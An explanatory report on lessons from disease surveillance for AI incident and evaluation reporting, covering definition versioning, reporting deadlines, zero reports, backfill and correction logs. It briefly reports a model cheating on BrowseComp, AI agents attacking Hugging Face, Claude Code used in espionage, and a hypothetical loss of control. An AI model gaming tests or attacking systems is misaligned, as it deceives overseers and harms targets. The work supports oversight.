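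comparability ratio = deaths from a cause under the new revision ÷ deaths from that cause under the old revision

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6974, because the new rules assigned about 30% fewer deaths to them. Suppose the rate was 100 deaths per million people in 1998 under the old rules and 72 in 1999 under the new ones (both numbers are invented). The rate appears to have fallen by 28%. But multiplying the 1998 rate by 0.6974 gives about 70 under the new rules, so the rate actually rose by about 3%. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5812, and an analyst who ignored it would have seen an alarming increase that came mostly from the change in coding.

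CDC warns against applying one ratio to every age group, race or sex. In the Lyme figures, for example, the reported rate for people aged 75 to 79 was 2.2 times the earlier average, while the rate for children aged 5 to 9 rose by only 11.5%.

Counting twice is expensive if people have to read every record. Software could do much of the work if the definitions were machine-readable. Gomes Ferreira, Anžel and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Syndrome Definition*, propose a JSON format for this. It breaks a case definition into criteria and joins them with AND, OR or AT_LEAST. The European definition of measles that they quote would become:

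fever AND maculopapular rash AND AT_LEAST 1 of (cough, coryza, conjunctivitis)

Coryza is a runny nose, and a maculopapular rash has flat and raised spots. The Indian definition of a suspected case requires only the fever and rash, or a health worker's suspicion of measles. A child with a fever and rash but none of the other symptoms would count in India but not under the European definition. A program could produce both totals from a line list with these symptoms, but it could apply the clause about suspicion only if someone had recorded the suspicion.

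The format has separate version fields for the case definition and the schema, so users can distinguish a change in the definition from a change in the schema. A definition can also be marked as deprecated, which means users should no longer adopt it, but it remains available for old data.

The project is still small, with 40 definitions in its first dataset. The researchers did not measure how accurately their tool, which uses a language model, converts written definitions into the format. The format also cannot supply information that nobody collected. For example, a program could not apply the old Lyme definition to most of the 2022 cases, because the clinical details are missing.

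### An example with near misses

Suppose an AI incident database counts only events that caused harm. In 2029 it adopts version 2 of its definition, which includes near misses, and for that year its staff count under both versions. All the numbers are invented:

| Year | Version 1: harm only | Version 2: harm and near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | Not collected |
| 2028 | 110 | Not collected |
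| 2029 | 121 | 242 |
| 2030 | Not counted | 266 |

Without a version field, a program would plot 100, 110, 242 and 266, and a reader might conclude that AI had suddenly become much more dangerous. The field lets the program at least end one line in 2029 and start another. The two lines can be connected because incidents in 2029 were counted under both versions. Version 2 gave twice the count of version 1 that year (242 ÷ 121), so the 266 incidents in 2030 correspond to about 133 under the old definition. Under that definition, the series is 100, 110, 121 and 133, which is steady growth of about 10% a year.

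The ratio is uncertain because there are so few incidents. If harms and near misses occur independently and at random, the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.8 and 2.3. The 2030 figure would then correspond to about 116 to 150 incidents, so analysts couldn't rule out a small fall. For a single industry with five or six incidents, the ratio would be almost useless.

The ratio can also change. Suppose in 2030 companies improved their logs and reported 200 near misses, while harmful incidents still numbered 133. The total would be 333, and dividing it by two would give about 167. Harm would appear to have risen by 38% when it had really risen by 10%.

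Labeling near misses avoids both problems for later years, because the database's staff can then count the 133 harmful incidents directly. They need the ratio only to estimate what the totals for 2027 and 2028 would have been with near misses included. A definition is easiest to widen when the old category stays intact within the new one.

### Tests, crash rules and categories that keep changing

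Benchmarks can change within days. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect harness, gives each test a version such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could make scores incomparable, such as a new prompt or a corrected scoring rule. The letter changes when people have to run the test differently, such as after a setting is renamed. Because the two parts are independent, a user can tell from the version whether a change may have affected the comparability of scores, how the test is run, or both.

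MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, moved from 3-A to 4-B between 19 and 26 February 2026. The new version raised the time limit to six minutes per task, so a model could score higher without being any better. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the problem with example scores:

| Test version | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
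| 3 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 92.0% | 95.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o on 3, GPT-5 on 4 | 90.9% | 95.5% | 4.6 |

Even the gaps within one version are smaller than the uncertainty in these example scores, so none of them would prove that GPT-5 was better.

Unlike epidemiologists, evaluators can repeat the event. They can run old models on the new version of the test, or new models on the old version. Both take time and money, especially when testing agents. Developers may retire old commercial models, so evaluators should run them on the new version while they are still available.

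The rules for reporting incidents also change, and incidents cannot be rerun. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the definition of a "crash" has stayed consistent. But a 2025 amendment changed which crashes companies must report. For example, if another car bumps a stationary self-driving car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the company generally no longer has to report the crash unless it meets a severity criterion. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash when they have nothing different to add. Both changes would reduce the number of reports even if the cars drove no better.

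NHTSA publishes data in the amended format separately and keeps files from earlier versions in an archive. This prevents people from mixing them by accident, but anyone who wants a continuous trend still has to construct it. That is easier when a reporting rule becomes narrower, because an analyst can apply the new rule to old records if those records show the cost of the damage and which vehicle hit the other. When a rule becomes wider, the old records don't contain the events it adds.

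Some categories also stay useful longer than others. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a taxonomy based on AI methods had been designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Adding a category for transformers would help only briefly, because most new incidents would fall into it and it would no longer distinguish them. A category such as financial loss lasts longer because it describes what happened to the victim.

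Revising the taxonomy every year would keep it current but make the trend less reliable. Each revision needs its own period of double counting, and the conversion errors accumulate. If each conversion ratio had a standard error of about 6%, as in the example above, and the errors were independent, the combined conversion after ten revisions would have a standard error of about 20%, enough to hide two years of 10% growth. Statisticians revise the classification of causes of death only about every 10 to 20 years.

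A database can avoid some revisions by adding a new taxonomy alongside the old one, as the AI Incident Database does. The old labels keep their meaning, but someone must continue applying them to new incidents or the old series stops.

### A small core with extensions

Container versioning transfers to AI with little adaptation because it depends on software practice rather than on anything specific to disease. Keeping the meaning of the data stable is harder, because the AI systems in incident reports, and the ways they fail, can look quite different after two years, whereas measles has had the same main symptoms for centuries.

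A schema can keep a small core of fields constant and put everything else in extensions that have their own versions. CDC's generic guide is such a core. Counts of cases by state and week did not depend on the 14 fields that CDC added to the STD guide. An AI incident core could contain the date, the system and its version, whether anyone was harmed, and the type and severity of the harm. An extension for agents could add the number of agents and the tools they could use, and could be revised as agents change.

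The main objection is that a core small enough to stay fixed may leave out what people most need to know. Few people designing an incident form in 2020 would have asked for the number of agents, which matters for the Hugging Face break-in. If a field like this becomes essential, it has to move from an extension into the core, and older records will lack it. CDC's core more than doubled in its second version. A field can also keep its name while its meaning changes. For example, "model" is no longer a simple field when a product sends each request to one of several models. Reviewers of Every Eval Ever have already raised this case, and its maintainers have postponed dealing with it until they make the schema more modular.

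For incidents, the core still seems worth having if it describes harm and leaves technology to the extensions. Some old records will lack fields that later become important, but a basic count of harmful incidents can continue. For evaluations, a core can standardize how people record scores but not which tests matter, because evaluators can't use a test to compare new models once they all pass it. To compare models across many years, evaluators would have to run several models on both the old test and its replacement before retiring the old one.

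## How often, and how fast, should reports be due?

Keeping the same fields lets people compare reports from year to year, but a health department trying to stop an outbreak also needs to hear about a case while it can still act. Public health agencies therefore use a fixed schedule for routine counts and urgent notice for dangerous events. AI laws rely on urgent notice for incidents and make little use of scheduled reports. Companies mostly publish evaluation results when they launch a product.

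### Urgent notice, weekly counts and annual counts

The child with measles in Virginia would enter the national data on three schedules. CDC and CSTE ask states to notify CDC of a measles case within 24 hours, and of a few other diseases, such as smallpox, within four hours. The state also includes the child in its provisional weekly count, and CDC adds the child to the final annual count long afterwards.

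Urgent reports are meant to let someone respond in time. A measles vaccine can still protect people if they get it within 72 hours of exposure, so a report that arrives two weeks after a child exposes classmates is too late for the vaccine to protect them, however accurate it is. An urgent report can be rough, because staff will check the details while they trace contacts.

The weekly count shows whether the disease is spreading, which a single notification can't. An irregular calendar can distort it, as with the measles counts around Thanksgiving. It can also be slow. Fairchild and colleagues found in 2018 that most surveillance systems ran at least one or two weeks behind. The annual count gives states time to add late laboratory results and remove duplicates, so it suits research on long-term trends, but it comes too late to help control an outbreak.

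### Why a report of zero is useful

When clinics send only urgent notices, nobody knows whether a missing report means that there were no cases or that the person who files the reports was on holiday. Polio programmes deal with this by asking clinics to report every week, even when they have seen no children with acute flaccid paralysis, the sudden limp weakness that polio can cause. If a report is missing, a supervisor knows to call the clinic.

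The programmes can also check whether the zeros are believable, because other illnesses cause the same kind of paralysis as polio. WHO expects a working system to find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, so a region with a million children under 15 should find about 10. If it reports none all year, its clinics probably aren't looking for them.

The EU, California and New York rules on AI incidents all require a report only after an incident. A developer that has never sent California a report may have had no critical safety incident, failed to notice one, or decided that it didn't qualify. If developers had to report every quarter, even when they had no incidents, the state would at least have a claim to check. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements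 about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly filed a false report of zero incidents could plausibly face a penalty, whereas a developer that files nothing is harder to challenge.

A report of zero incidents would be more useful if it also described how the developer had looked for them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A report of zero based only on automated alerts would therefore deserve little confidence.

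### Three readings of the same dates

A calendar works only if everyone agrees on the period that each count covers. *Epidemiological Data Challenges* illustrates the problem with three weekly counts, which are dated 7, 14 and 21 August 2014. The date could be the first day of the week, the last day, or the day after the week ended:

| Date in the file | Cases | First day | Last day | Day after |
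|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 2 | 7–13 August | 1–7 August | 31 July–6 August |
| 14 August | 5 | 14–20 August | 8–14 August | 7–13 August |
| 21 August | 4 | 21–27 August | 15–21 August | 14–20 August |

Suppose a town closed its swimming pool on the morning of 14 August to stop the disease, and the file gives 14 August as the date for the week with the peak of five cases. Those cases came after the closure if the date is the first day of the week, but before it if the date is the day after the week ended. An analyst could reach opposite conclusions about the closure from the same file.

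CDC's tables use numbered Sunday-to-Saturday weeks, called epidemiological weeks, which remove this ambiguity. In this system, "2016, week 20" always means 15 to 21 May. Some health departments still use dates. Texas labelled a flu report "10/3/15", the last day of week 39, while much of the data inside used week numbers. Week numbers also need to be labelled with the system they follow, because Japan's weeks start on Monday.

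For influenza reporting, Poland divided every month into exactly four "weeks". In May 2016 they lasted 7, 8, 7 and 9 days. If 10 people had fallen ill every day, the counts would have been 70, 80, 70 and 90, an apparent increase of 29% from the third week to the fourth.

California's annual report on AI incidents will have a similar problem. Under the law, as published by Counsel Stack, the report covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since its previous report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date of 1 January each year, starting in 2027. If an incident happens in November 2027 and the office reviews it in December, it belongs in the report due in January 2028. If the office doesn't review it until mid-January, it belongs in the report due in January 2029. The totals will therefore depend partly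 on how quickly the office reviews incidents. The office could fix this by also giving totals by the month in which the incidents happened.

### The legal deadlines, and which ones apply

The table shows the main deadlines for AI incident reports as of December 2026:

| Rule | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | In practice, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
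| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From 1 January 2027 |

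The EU's day limits for high-risk systems come from Article 73 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. A company has longer to report a death than a power failure, plausibly because a power failure can still be spreading, while linking a death to software may take medical evidence. The 10 days allowed for reporting a death are an outer limit, and the company has to report immediately once it suspects that its system caused the death.

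Sources disagree about when these deadlines start to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The disagreement arises because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, delayed three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the delayed sections, so in practice the deadlines start on Latvijas Banka's dates.

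Even after those dates, the reports will not cover every high-risk system. Companies can keep selling a system that was already on the market without new obligations, as long as they don't significantly change its design. Reports may become more common over several years simply because new systems replace old ones.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 under *Article 113* of the amended Act, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The power to fine developers of these models came a year later. The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents involving these models. The Code of Practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have had a five-day limit if the Code covered the model.

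These reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. For high-risk systems, companies will normally report to national authorities. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will receive the reports for systems it supervises, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for New York, but legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final version also requires a report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has happened.

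### When the clock starts

The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model on 1 March 2027, and someone is seriously injured. On 6 March the developer finds logs suggesting that its model was responsible, and on 20 March its investigators confirm this.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 6 March, when the developer has a reasonable belief | 9 March |
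| EU Code of Practice | 6 March, when the developer becomes aware of its model's likely involvement | 21 March |
| California, if "discovering" an incident means suspecting it | 6 March | 21 March |
| California, if "discovering" an incident means confirming it | 20 March | 4 April |

SB 53 does not define discovery. Route Fifty describes the California duty as applying only when an incident has definitely happened, which supports the later date. On that reading, California could hear about the injury 26 days after New York, and a developer would have a reason to investigate slowly. New York's wording avoids creating that incentive.

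None of these deadlines starts to run until the developer learns of the incident. A developer that takes three months to notice a failure is still on time if it reports three days later. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers set targets for their average time to detect an incident. Regulators could measure this delay if reports gave separate dates for the incident, its detection and the submission. But the only date SB 53 requires California's reporting mechanism to include is the date of the incident. Unless the mechanism also requires the date of discovery, officials can't tell from a report whether the developer met the 15-day deadline.

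If a deadline is set in hours, the form also needs to record the time of day when the incident was detected. The template by Sidhu and colleagues records the time of submission to the minute, but only the date of detection. If a developer detected an incident on Monday and reported it on Thursday afternoon, the form would not show whether 72 hours had passed.

Short deadlines are easier to meet if the first report can be incomplete. Article 73 allows a company to send an incomplete report and then a complete one, but sets no deadline for the second. The Code of Practice calls for an update at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California and New York, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Making updates optional seems a mistake, particularly in New York, where reports are due within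 72 hours and so will often be wrong about the cause.

Article 73 gives companies a separate reason to contact the authority early, because a company may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause until it has told the authority what it plans to do. The authority has seven days from receiving the incident report to take appropriate measures, so the quick report has a clear use.

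### What launch-day results leave out

Developers usually publish evaluation results with a new model, and SB 53 requires large developers to do so. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They can do this in a system card. This timing is useful because people can read about the risks when they start using the model. New York has adopted similar language, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

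But the duty applies only when a developer deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. A developer can use a model internally, perhaps to write code or run experiments, for months or even indefinitely without publishing anything about it.

Changes after release are another gap. SB 53 requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what counts. Ten small updates could together make a model much more capable without any of them requiring a report. A better scaffold released months later can also make the launch-day score obsolete, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

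Some results also arrive too late for the launch report, because an outside evaluator may need several weeks to test a model properly, especially if the tests involve long tasks or human experts. SB 53 requires developers to state in the launch report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to add what the evaluators find later. Later results may therefore appear in a separate paper or not at all.

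Tying reports to launches also makes it hard to compare companies' progress over time. If one company releases five models in a year and another releases one, the first will have five sets of results and the second only one, even though the second may have improved its internal models just as quickly.

Reporting on a fixed schedule would fill some of these gaps. Suppose a company starts using a model internally in February and releases it in September. Under the present rules, the public sees the first results in September. If the company reported every quarter on the most capable model it was using, the first results would be due at the end of March. In June it could report that nothing had changed, just as a clinic reports zero cases for a week.

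### Quarterly and half-yearly examples

A few partial versions of such a calendar already exist:

| Source | What is due | Schedule | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | The state, confidentially |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same summary | Every three months | The state, confidentially |
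| EU Code of Practice | Updated report on a developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed | The AI Office |
| Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026 | Report on the overall risk from its models | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions |

California's version is the most interesting because it covers models the public may not know about. Cal OES accepts the summaries through the same portal as incident reports. But the developer can propose its own timetable, and the duty covers "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. A developer that did no assessment in a quarter might have nothing to summarise, and the law doesn't clearly require it to tell the state so. The developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses this risk, which limits the loophole, but officials could more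 easily notice a missed assessment if every large developer had to send something each quarter.

Anthropic's reports show that a developer can publish on a schedule, but the schedule comes from Anthropic's own policy, which it could change. The reports also contain prose discussions of risk, without a series of scores that software could compare between quarters.

### Choosing a cadence

Urgent notice is better for severe incidents, and New York's 72-hour deadline looks closer to right than California's 15 days. If someone is using a model in an attack, or a developer has lost control of its model, officials may need to warn other companies the same week.

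The first report should be due within 72 hours, but it should be short and allow "unknown" as an answer, because a company can't establish much in that time and the people who understand the failure will be busy fixing it. New York's standard of reasonable belief will produce some false alarms, but these should be manageable because few events involve the deaths, catastrophic harm or serious deception that the law covers.

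The objection is much stronger for minor incidents, particularly if officials have to review every report by hand, as Sidhu and colleagues note. As with near misses, periodic totals would take less work than individual reports and would still show a pattern. A quarterly schedule would be frequent enough, and companies should send the totals even when they are zero.

Developers should report evaluation results on a regular schedule as well as at launch. Most test results don't require action within hours, and a rushed test may involve fewer runs or less effort to draw out what the model can do. A large developer could afford to run a small set of tests every quarter, with the same test versions and settings each time, and could run expensive agent tests less often.

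With fixed due dates, a company could start using a powerful new model internally the day after a report was due and say nothing about it for three months. A launch report doesn't help if the model stays inside the company. A better rule would also require a report when a developer first makes extensive use of a much more capable model. Developers would object to publishing these results because rivals would learn what was coming, so the regulator could receive them immediately and the public could see them later.

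Some evaluation results call for urgent notice. If a test in April shows that an internal model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the regulator shouldn't have to wait until the end of June to find out. SB 53 would not treat this finding as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The state would learn of it in the next quarterly summary, or later if the developer had chosen a slower schedule.

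## How should corrections and late data be recorded?

Anyone who has to report within 72 hours, or publish a count every week, will often need to revise the report. The publisher can replace the old value, or keep both versions and record when each one appeared. Replacing it is simpler and leaves readers with a single number, but then nobody can check whether a past decision or forecast made sense given what people knew at the time.

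### Why the newest count is usually too low

Suppose a man falls ill with measles on a Thursday, sees a doctor on Saturday and gets his laboratory result the following Wednesday. If the health department publishes its weekly count that Wednesday morning, before the result arrives, it will have to add him later to the count for the week he fell ill. These late additions are called backfill. Older weeks have had more time to receive them, so the newest count is nearly always the least complete.

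These invented counts grow over three publications:

| Week ending | Published 10 June | Published 17 June | Published 24 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 40 | 52 | 56 |
| 13 June | - | 44 | 57 |
| 20 June | - | - | 46 |

On 17 June, an official would have seen weekly counts of 52 and then 44 cases, a fall of 15%, and might have closed an extra vaccination clinic. A week later, the counts for the same two weeks had risen to 56 and 57. If the publisher had overwritten the old figures, anyone who reviewed the closure in July would find no fall and might think the official had ignored the data. CDC's emergency CSV uploads carry this risk unless someone keeps the old files, because each upload replaces the year's earlier data.

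To avoid the problem, a database can store every published count as its own row with two dates, one for the week the count describes and one for the day it was published. The table above becomes six rows. To find out what readers could see on 17 June, software ignores rows published later and takes the newest remaining row for each week, which gives 52 and 44.

The software can also compare counts made equally long after each week ended. The first counts for the three weeks were 40, 44 and 46, so cases were probably rising, although the latest publication seems to show a fall from 57 to 46.

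### How the Delphi group keeps old versions

The Delphi group, which forecasts epidemics at Carnegie Mellon University, runs a public database called Epidata that works this way. It has more than 1,600 indicators and over 5 billion records, and it preserves each version of the data (Federoff, 2026, *Delphi Group Uses Data To Forecast the Flu and Other Epidemics*). Many of the original sources don't keep a convenient public record of their revisions (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021, *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*), so Delphi collects copies of their data and tracks the changes itself.

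CMU Delphi's *Accessing versioned data* gives the example of the share of doctor visits in Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020 that were related to COVID-19. The share is 2.3% in the data as of 7 May but 5.1% in the latest version, from 4 July, which users get if they don't specify a date. Anyone who judged an early May decision by the later number would assume that officials had known about more than twice as much illness as the data then showed.

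For Delphi's signals based on medical insurance claims, Reinhart and colleagues found a median difference of more than 10% between the first and final values, and estimates typically took about 30 days to come within 5% of the final value. The percentage of visits that are for COVID-19 can be revised up or down, because late claims add to both the COVID-19 visits and the total visits. In June 2020, the early estimates were too high in Arizona and too low in New York.

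Case and death counts changed less regularly. On 16 July 2020, San Antonio, Texas, reported 4,810 cases that technical problems had delayed over the previous two weeks. They looked like a sudden surge when counted by report date. Moving them to the days they occurred would remove the surge but revise two weeks of published counts. A database that records both dates lets readers see when the cases occurred and when the public learned of them.

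Some counts settle much faster than others. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) reports that Massachusetts health officials received more than 90% of confirmed COVID-19 cases within seven days. Insurance claims in north-eastern states generally took about 60 days to reach the same level. In most states, the numbers for claims dated 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to stop changing much.

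### A forecast tested on data from the future

Final data can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Aygün and colleagues reported that ERA, an AI system from Google, had beaten CDC's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11%. They ran the test after the 2024/25 season and gave ERA the revised counts, while the teams behind CDC's forecast had only the counts available each week.

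Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the results by how much the last available count later changed. They measured error with a score that penalises forecasts for missing the true value and for being too vague:

| Later change in the last available count | ERA's error compared with CDC's forecast |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | Equal |
| 1–5% | 8% lower |
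| 5–10% | 5% lower |
| 10–25% | 10% lower |
| More than 25% | 31% lower |

ERA had no advantage where the data had barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total gap. Bracher and Funk concluded that nearly all of the gain came from the revised data.

They were still impressed that ERA had matched CDC's forecast. A substantially revised version later competed in real time during the 2025/26 season and ranked first for all three diseases in the contest. The first test had therefore exaggerated the performance of a system that was already good. Using snapshots from 2024/25 would have prevented this, so keeping old versions helps only if researchers use them. Roni Rosenfeld, who co-founded Delphi, told Federoff that training a forecasting model on finalised data is "cheating".

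### Estimating the cases still to come

Officials can't wait two months for a count to settle, so statisticians estimate what it will become. This is nowcasting. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes incomplete data as a "reporting triangle" that the statistician tries to turn into a square. The invented counts form a triangle if the columns show how old each count is:

| Week ending | First count | One week later | Two weeks later |
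|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 40 | 52 | 56 |
| 13 June | 44 | 57 | ? |
| 20 June | 46 | ? | ? |

Counts grew by about 30% in the first week after publication, from a total of 84 to 109 for the two weeks with data. They grew by about 8% in the second week, from 52 to 56. If they stop growing after that, the estimate for the week ending 20 June is:

46 × (109 ÷ 84) × (56 ÷ 52) ≈ 64 cases

The same method gives about 61 for the week before. The series is then 56, 61 and 64, a steady rise that the published figures did not show.

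A real nowcast uses much more history and gives a range of likely values. Tang and colleagues tested a model that learns from past revisions. It cut the average error in the first release from about 57% to 15% for the share of insurance claims related to COVID-19, and from about 14% to 6% for the share of positive antigen tests.

Nowcasting fails when reporting delays change. If the laboratory in the invented example had hired more staff and reported almost every case at once, the true count would be close to 46, and the estimate of 64 would cause needless alarm. The model by Tang and colleagues became less accurate during the Omicron wave, when the huge number of infections abruptly changed how reports arrived. Agencies should therefore publish the reported count beside the estimate.

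### Corrections, retractions and disputes in Every Eval Ever

An evaluation score is much less likely to grow with time, because the test is normally over before the result is published. If the score changes, someone has probably found a mistake or changed the method. Every Eval Ever, the shared database of evaluation results, has proposed rules for handling such changes.

Under these rules, maintainers never edit the content of an accepted record, because other people's analyses may depend on it. Batzner and colleagues distinguish three situations:

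| Situation | What the maintainers do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Add a new record, and link the old and new records to each other |
| Retraction | Keep the record, but flag it as retracted and give a brief reason |
| Dispute | Keep the record, flag it as disputed and link to the discussion |

Take the record of GPT-4o's score of 0.713 on MMLU-Pro. Suppose the contributor had swapped two digits and the source actually gave 0.731. (This error is invented.) The correction would produce two linked records:

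| Field | Original record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | A | B |
| MMLU-Pro score | 0.713 | 0.731 |
| superseded_by | B | (empty) |
| preceded_by | (empty) | A |

The real IDs are long random codes. A program that needs the current score can follow the link to B, and someone checking an article that quoted 0.713 can still find A. If the source had tested the wrong model, there would be no correct score to add, so the maintainers would retract A and state the reason.

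Now suppose OpenAI objected that the evaluator had used an outdated harness. The maintainers would mark A as disputed and invite OpenAI to submit a result from the current harness. If both methods were valid, they would not decide which result was right. This is sensible for a project that lacks the resources to rerun every test, but a developer could easily dispute every low score. Readers would then have to judge the objections themselves, so the link to the discussion would be more useful to them than the flag.

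The rules call for a reason for a retraction but not for a correction, and they don't include a date for the flags. Each record has a required timestamp for its creation and an optional one for the test, which roughly match Delphi's two dates. But to reconstruct what the database showed on a past date, a user would also need the edit history to see when maintainers added each flag. Batzner and colleagues call the rules a proposal, and nobody had disputed a record when they wrote them.

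### System cards that changed after publication

Developers already revise their system cards, and some publish changelogs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists four changes to scores in the month after release:

| Test | First score | Corrected score | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 70.7% | 70.6% | 10 February |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 17 February |
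| BrowseComp (web research), one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 6 March |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 6 March |

The last three scores changed because better software found more cases in which the model had cheated or reached answers in unintended ways. For the single-agent BrowseComp score, Anthropic marked three answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setup, so results for other setups may still include answers that should not count.

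All four corrections lowered Anthropic's own scores by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A change to the wording of a safety commitment may matter more. The card had referred to a promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. On 10 February, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", which could cover fewer models. It explained that the new wording matched the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card, which readers can check.

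The changelog gives the old and new text for each of these changes. Anthropic also has an earlier edition of the card at a separate address, with a changelog that ends on 10 February. Anyone with both addresses can compare the full text.

A correction can also change the reported conditions of a test. Six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section of its *System Card* (2026) for that model. A competitor that had copied the 1M limit would have run a different test. A database that records this correction should also flag any comparison that relied on the old limit.

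The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a different problem, because its changelog describes changes without quoting all the text they replaced. In June 2026, Anthropic changed how Fable 5's safeguards handled requests about developing frontier language models and updated the card to match (Anthropic, 2026). The changelog also records that Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards because it was no longer relevant.

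The footnote could still matter to someone studying what Anthropic knew at launch, even if it was irrelevant to new users. If the first description was accurate when Anthropic published it, Delphi would treat the change as a value for a new date, not a correction. A system card could do the same by keeping the launch description and adding the new one below it.

### Incident accounts that changed

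Incident accounts change for more reasons, because investigators keep learning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets. The first version gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives both versions in a note at the end. The original figure could have been hundreds of times too high, and a news story or database that had copied it would not update automatically.

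The accounts of the Hugging Face break-in changed more. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July 2026 and added seven points to the same post about a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the update disclosed that the attack had involved four accounts on four other services. Before METR gave its figure of about 700 attacking agents in late August, people had believed there were one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

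Hugging Face also edited its account, correcting how long the attack had lasted and what the affected datasets contained. On 30 July, it corrected its description of outside parties' role and softened a claim about answer keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The edit made clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, had not taken part in OpenAI's deployment. People named in an incident report have a strong interest in such corrections reaching everyone who copied the first version.

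These changes resemble backfill, since a difficult investigation will turn up more accounts and agents as it proceeds. But the update dates show only when the public learned each fact, so an outsider can't tell whether the company was slow to discover it or slow to disclose it.

### What a revision log needs

Tang and colleagues attribute most revisions in disease data to reporting delays, and only a small share to lost or mistyped cases. Health departments can predict from experience much of the rise in case counts as late reports arrive. An AI developer may receive late information too, but it might also revise a disclosure because the first version was unflattering.

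The direction of corrections offers a clue to whether a developer rechecks its bad results more carefully than its good ones. If errors were equally likely to raise or lower its scores, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more of its next ten corrections raised them. Such a pattern would suggest selective rechecking even if every correction was accurate. But some checks naturally move scores in one direction, such as better cheating detection, which usually lowers them. Readers therefore need to know the reason for each change as well as its size.

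A log entry for the BrowseComp correction might look like this:

| Field | Entry | In Anthropic's changelog? |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new values | 83.97%, 83.73% | Yes |
| Reason code | Scoring error | As a sentence |
| Evidence | Three answers reached in unintended ways | Yes |
| Author of the change | Name or team | No |
| Date of the change | 6 March 2026 | Yes |
| Date someone found the problem | Unknown | No |
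| Copy held by someone else | Location and hash | No |

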